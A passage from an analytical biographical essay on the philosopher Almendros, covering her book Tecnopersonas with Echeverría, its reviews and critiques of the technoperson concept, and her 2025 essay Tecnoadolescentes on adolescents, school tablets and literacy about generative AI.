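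Public clouds would worsen a problem that Echeverría and Almendros describe in the appendix, where they observe that the pandemic had strengthened state power and social control. A government that stored its citizens' data would have more of both. Separate courts might restrain it, but only if they were as independent of the state as of the companies.

The Declaration has a different weakness. Ambrosini reported that Almendros and Echeverría pointed out that it addresses states, whereas the third environment consists of networks. Rewriting it would not give anyone the power to enforce it against a company. The most likely enforcers are states and unions of states, whose power over technology Almendros and Echeverría had largely dismissed. Their proposals are more convincing if that judgment was wrong.

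### The Argentine edition and the reviews

In 2023 Grama published a 375-page edition of the book in Buenos Aires, with a slightly reworded subtitle, *Cómo nos transforman las tecnologías*. It has two parts instead of three, with all seven chapters in the first and the experiments in the second, and it keeps the appendix on the virus. The main addition is a prologue in the form of a letter by Vilma Coccoz, a psychoanalyst who went into exile from the Argentine dictatorship and met Echeverría in the Basque Country. The argument appears to be the same. A second edition has a prologue by José Tono Martínez and an epilogue, and its table of contents no longer lists the appendix.

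Reviewers were mostly favourable. Maomed-Parraguez (2020) reviewed the book in *Anuario Filosófico* the year it appeared, and other reviews followed in Spain and Argentina. Di Gregori praised the authors for judging technology's effects without technophobia, and considered their work a desirable way of doing philosophy today.

Almendros received less attention than Echeverría. Ambrosini presented the book as a milestone in his career, and her bibliography gives Almendros's name as L. Sáez Rueda. Ambrosini had good reason to stress the book's continuity with Echeverría's earlier work, but this emphasis makes it hard to see what Almendros contributed.

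The most sensible objection in the early reviews was that the book has too many words beginning with *tecno-*. "Technoperson" may be useful, but it is less clear that readers also need "technotime", "technospace" and "technolanguage". Almendros and Echeverría's ready answer was that they abuse *tecno-* because *tecno-* abuses us. Echeverría later gave a better answer, writing that the prefix generates possible concepts, only some of which will prove useful. By that standard, "technoperson" is fairly useful in the case of the dead shopkeeper, but "technotime" adds little to the ordinary complaint that people have to be available all day.

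Reviewers also objected to the book's treatment of the cyborg. The American philosopher Donna Haraway used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, in a 1985 essay to question fixed boundaries between humans, animals and technology. Echeverría and Almendros declared it a failure, but one reader found this too harsh, on the grounds that cyborgs were already common in 1985 and that the book neglected Haraway's later work. Sánchez Arrieta treated the technoperson and the cyborg as opposites. In his account, a company owns the technoperson, whereas the cyborg can take technology back and use it freely.

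Almendros and Echeverría could reply that they were describing something different, since nobody needs an implant to have a technoperson. They could also point to their call for users to rebel, which shows that they did not think people were helpless. Sánchez Arrieta's contrast still reveals a gap in the book. The rebellion comes from users rather than technopersons, so the book's main concept describes domination much better than freedom.

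A further criticism concerned feminism. Almendros and Echeverría called the lords of the clouds "technopatriarchs" and wanted to abolish or multiply gender in the third environment, where identities need not follow bodies. They also wrote that the subject of feminism is all citizens, and criticised the practice of naming both genders in Spanish with *-a* and *-o* endings. The objection is that women cannot challenge a specific form of domination without a collective name for those who suffer it. The authors can rightly answer that equal rights are everyone's concern, but this does not meet the objection, because people can share a cause without suffering the same harm. Their view of grammar is also hard to reconcile with their belief that choosing a language is often a political decision.

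### A citizen, a robot and a fictional character

It is unclear whether one concept can cover all three types of technoperson. The general definition refers to natural or legal persons, so it fits a citizen or a company but not a robot or a cartoon character. Echeverría and Almendros wanted to classify things by their actions. They answer, as Ambrosini explained it, that technopersons differ in their values and ways of acting, not in their underlying nature.

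Using one word for such different things works for questions about ownership and influence. A citizen's profile, a domestic robot and a video-game character all depend on computer systems and affect how people behave. In each case one can ask who owns the system, who sets its rules and who profits. The shared word makes it easier to notice that the answer is often the same company.

The comparison between robots and technopersons does not work for questions about rights and responsibility. Kovacic and Navarro, discussing Echeverría's concept as it stood in 2017, argued that the debate over whether robots are moral agents is not comparable to the debate over the autonomy of technopersons. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, so that the robots could be responsible for damage they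 cause. More than 200 experts signed a letter against the idea. Nobody had a similar dispute about the data trails that people leave behind, which Kovacic and Navarro compared to disposable waste.

Echeverría and Almendros also drew on the economist Amartya Sen, who judged how well people are doing by their "capabilities", the things they are really able to do and be. They applied this idea to technopersons, including companies. Ambrosini thought this an advance because it allows for agents who have different values and do more than maximise their gains. But Sen cared about capabilities because a human life can go well or badly. A company that deletes a profile does not harm the profile, though it may do its user considerable harm.

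Treating technopersonhood as a matter of degree does not solve this problem. A robot depends on computers for everything it does, so it should be more of a technoperson than any citizen, yet it has a much weaker claim to protection. If technopersons as such had human rights, Amazon and a cartoon character would have them too. Echeverría and Almendros's proposals make sense only if the rights belong to the human beings behind the technopersons, so the relevant concept is the older one of a person.

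The appendix stretches the concept furthest. Echeverría and Almendros argued that the coronavirus became an "infovirus" as information about it spread, and then a technoperson, with effects on people's emotions and a contest over vaccine patents. The virus did have a public presence beyond its biology, but by that standard any war or football club that people follow online is also a technoperson. They had objected to Floridi that the word "information" explains little if everything is information. The same objection applies to "technoperson" when they use it this broadly.

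## Work since the doctorate: adolescents, schools and generative AI

Since receiving her doctorate in November 2021, Almendros has applied the idea of the technoperson to adolescents in a short essay, *Tecnoadolescentes* (2025). She has also begun to speak in public about generative AI. Much less is known about her views on this subject, because the programmes of her talks give little more than titles.

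### Posts and talks

By February 2024 Almendros was at the University of Salamanca, according to a Universidad Complutense de Madrid conference programme, *Retos filosóficos en el entorno digital* (2024). In 2025 *Generación alfabeta*, TELOS's page on the launch of the magazine issue containing her essay, described her as a postdoctoral researcher there and mentioned research stays in Argentina, in Uruguay and at the IAS Research Centre of the University of the Basque Country. It is unclear whether she still held the Salamanca post in December 2026.

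On 23 June 2025, she was also fourth of fourteen on the Universidad de Salamanca's *Bolsa de trabajo* (2025), a hiring list for teaching jobs in philosophy of science. The list excludes anyone with a current lecturing contract at the university, so she did not have one on that date, though she may have had a research contract.

Almendros was one of four invited speakers at the Madrid conference, which was about philosophical problems of the digital environment. Echeverría spoke on the first day about how to govern digital environments. On the second day, 2 February, Almendros gave a lecture called "Agencia y cognición: epistemología para un mundo GPT" ("Agency and cognition: epistemology for a GPT world"), referring to OpenAI's GPT language models. The title suggests that she was returning to an argument she had made with Echeverría, that people mistake automatic devices for autonomous agents.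 A language model is a harder case than a thermostat because it can hold a conversation, but it is not known whether she thought this made any difference.

Later that year she joined a round table in San Sebastián on the opportunities and impact of AI, part of a one-day meeting of computer scientists and philosophers. UPV/EHU's *InfoFIA* gives the date as 12 December, without a year. The year was almost certainly 2024, because the programme was online before the end of December 2024 and one of the organisers was a new master's degree, whose study plan appeared in Boletín Oficial del País Vasco's *Resolución de 2 de mayo de 2024* (2024).

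Another member of the round table, Aitor González, had just given a talk on how to develop a public AI, with the Spanish language model Salamandra as his example. Almendros and Echeverría had made a similar proposal in *Tecnopersonas*, calling for public clouds under public management. A public model would raise the same worry about state power.

### How a smartwatch makes a technoperson

*Tecnoadolescentes* appeared in issue 127 of *Telos*, a magazine on technology and society published by the foundation of the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica. The issue was about children born since 2010. Almendros was its guest author, and she spoke at its launch in June 2025 with a scientist from Spain's data protection agency, Telefónica's director of public policy and a technology journalist.

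Almendros began by describing the informational turn, though she did not use that name. She wrote that digital watches, DVD players and early mobile phones had changed some habits, but that the larger change had come in the previous twenty years, with social networks and portable devices that made the internet available everywhere.

She then argued from Aristotle's view that people are social by nature. If people become who they are through their dealings with others, a technology that enters those dealings also affects who they become. Her example was the smartwatch, which turns its owner's calories, heartbeats, calls, messages and appointments into data. She concluded that, with all the other devices and applications people use, life as a whole had become computerised, and that this makes people technopersons.

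The smartwatch is a good example because it links data about the body to the wearer's schedule, and people usually wear it by choice. But it shows only that a device can record many parts of life. A runner who checks her pulse learns something about herself, but this may not change her identity. The record matters more when someone else can use it, such as an insurer who sets her premium or a company that predicts when tiredness will make her more likely to buy something. This point was central to Almendros and Echeverría's earlier work. In the essay, Almendros did not discuss what happens to the data after it leaves the watch, and she named no company.

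### Growing up without reference points

In her account, a technoadolescent is a young person who has grown up as a technoperson. Older people moved into onlife, where online and offline life merge, and can compare it with what came before, whereas adolescents are the first generation born into it.

Almendros argued that digital natives are comfortable but disoriented, as adults are, and that their problems are more acute. The beliefs, values and experience of earlier generations do not seem to help them, so they have reached a kind of deadlock. She wrote that without a past from which to think about the present, it is very hard to imagine a future. She attributed the high levels of uncertainty, anxiety and depression in society to this loss, and said that they had been getting worse among children and adolescents, especially since the pandemic.

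She wrote that social networks encourage young people to expose their private lives, share what is going well and reject whatever is difficult. In her view, adolescents then value privacy less and get less practice in coping with failure and frustration. She added that this makes it easier for them to accept a loss of freedom, which links the essay to her thesis on privacy.

The part about advice is convincing, since a father who never had a group chat at thirteen cannot draw on his own experience when his daughter's friends remove her from one. But he knows what it is like when friends leave someone out, and that may be more useful. Almendros showed only that adolescents may think the older generation's experience has stopped being useful, not that it has.

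Almendros's link between lost cultural reference points and mental illness needs more evidence than she gave. She cited a World Health Organization fact sheet on adolescent mental health, which is a reasonable source for how common such problems are. It cannot show that losing these reference points causes them, or separate that cause from poverty, trouble at home or the pandemic. In the same issue, according to TELOS's *Un mundo a la medida de las generaciones alfa y beta*, the psychologist Marino Pérez Álvarez treated adolescents' mental health as a symptom of society. Almendros could accept that description, but it does not establish how much of the trouble comes from screens.

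### Tablets, bodies and the evidence

In the essay, Almendros was most critical of what she called "tecnoescuelas", or technoschools. She believed that schools had adopted digital tools without enough thought because of what the writer Evgeny Morozov calls solutionism, the habit of treating every problem as one that technology can solve, for example by buying tablets to help pupils learn more.

She argued that the "plague" of tablets interferes with learning through physical activity because it detaches pupils from what they are, "a body with a brain, not a brain in a body". In her account, children learn what a cause is partly by acting on things around them, since the concept depends on an idea of space and time that is hard to form in any other way. Older pupils still benefit from physical work, such as drawing a diagram of causes and effects with pencil and paper, placing each event and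 connecting it to the others by hand. She thought this exercised what she called photographic memory and made the ideas easier to recall and relate later.

She cited two studies for the claim that digital tools have harmed children's physical interaction with their surroundings. Arabiat and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed research on interactive technology and child development. Such a review is only as strong as the studies that meet its criteria. Daud and colleagues (2020) carried out a case-control study of touch-screen use and hand skills among preschool children. Because this kind of study compares groups that already differ, it cannot by itself show which difference came first. Clumsier children may prefer screens, or parents who hand over a tablet may also have less time for drawing and building blocks.

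These studies are relevant to the sentence for which she cited them, but neither is about tablets in schools. A preschool child's grip is also very different from a fifteen-year-old's understanding of causality. Her claim that school tablets hold back adolescents' cognitive development is therefore her own inference, though she presented it as established fact. She cited no study for her claims about handwriting and memory.

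### Easy interfaces and dependence

Almendros next considered babies who can work a smartphone. Adults are surprised and often proud to see this, but she thought they should be worried. A device that a baby can operate takes very little understanding to use, and people who can use a device without understanding it have less reason to learn how it works. They will then always depend on what other people design for them.

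Almendros concluded from this that technological autonomy is unviable today, a point she credited to Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology who argues for a diversity of technologies instead of a single global model. She held that because these technologies define a way of life as well as serve it, a lack of technological autonomy inevitably leads to a lack of personal autonomy.

"Inevitably" is too strong, because people have long depended on things they could not design or repair. Few passengers understand a lift, yet it takes them to the floor they choose. A video feed also affects what people choose, because it selects what they see next based on what has kept them watching. Dependence on other people's designs threatens personal autonomy when the design influences a person's aims. Ease of use has little to do with it, since a complicated feed would be no better and a simple telephone can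 give an elderly person more independence.

Her argument about adults is more practical. She argued that many parents and grandparents are less familiar with these devices than the children are, so they mistake speed for skill and cannot supervise or advise. To illustrate the problem, she mentioned how young children are when they first come across pornography. She concluded that adults need education about technology as much as pupils do, and that an optimistic faith in technical solutions had hidden society's responsibilities towards the young.

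### What literacy can do about generative AI

Her remedy is critical technological literacy, which TELOS summarised as the ability to use, understand and question digital tools, and to decide how to live with them. Almendros wanted academics and journalists to do more to explain technology to the public, and thought the informational ecosystem already provided enough tools for this.

Almendros wrote in the essay that the good news is that it is not difficult to understand technologies well enough, including the newest, such as generative AI. This is the essay's only mention of generative AI, and she took no position there on AI safety or on how governments should regulate AI.

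She did not say what the understanding should be sufficient for. A person can learn in an afternoon that a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, that it can state falsehoods fluently, and that a company has trained it to answer in a certain way. Someone who knows this will check a chatbot's answer before relying on it. It is much harder to understand why the model gave a particular answer, and even the engineers who build these systems often cannot explain it.

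Her optimism is compatible with her claim that technological autonomy is unviable, but only if the literacy she recommends has modest aims. She argued that people who do not understand a technology will depend on its designers, but understanding it would not necessarily free them from that dependence. A pupil may know how a chatbot works and still have no say in what its makers train it to do, or in whether her school requires her to use it. Literacy would help her to use the system carefully, or to refuse it when she can. If personal autonomy requires technological autonomy, as Almendros wrote, such literacy would not be enough to restore it.

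Generative AI is also the clearest case of the easy interface she warned about, because anyone who can write a sentence can use it. By her argument, people should have very little reason to learn how it works. She did not make this connection, and it makes her good news less reassuring, because people may never gain an understanding they don't need, even when it is easy to gain.

The remedy is also hard to reconcile with her first article, where she wanted citizens to have power over research and not just more scientific literacy. The word "critical" preserves some of that ambition, but the essay describes no procedure by which parents, pupils or voters could make decisions about the technology they learn to understand. In *Tecnopersonas*, teaching children the languages behind their screens was one of several measures, whereas the essay relies almost entirely on education. The help it expects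 comes from an informational ecosystem that she had earlier described as belonging largely to the lords of the clouds.

At the end of the essay, Almendros returned to politics. She wrote that generations Z, alpha and beta were born into a world without clear boundaries between economic, political, social and technological power, and do not find it strange when technology magnates hold government office. This was a prediction for generation beta, whose first births TELOS dates to 2025. She also thought that democratic values meant less to the young than to their elders. She asked older people to stop behaving as if they were already safe or beaten, and suggested that the deadlock might hold as many possibilities as there are young people. She wrote that adults should pay attention to young people, which is sometimes easier without a screen.
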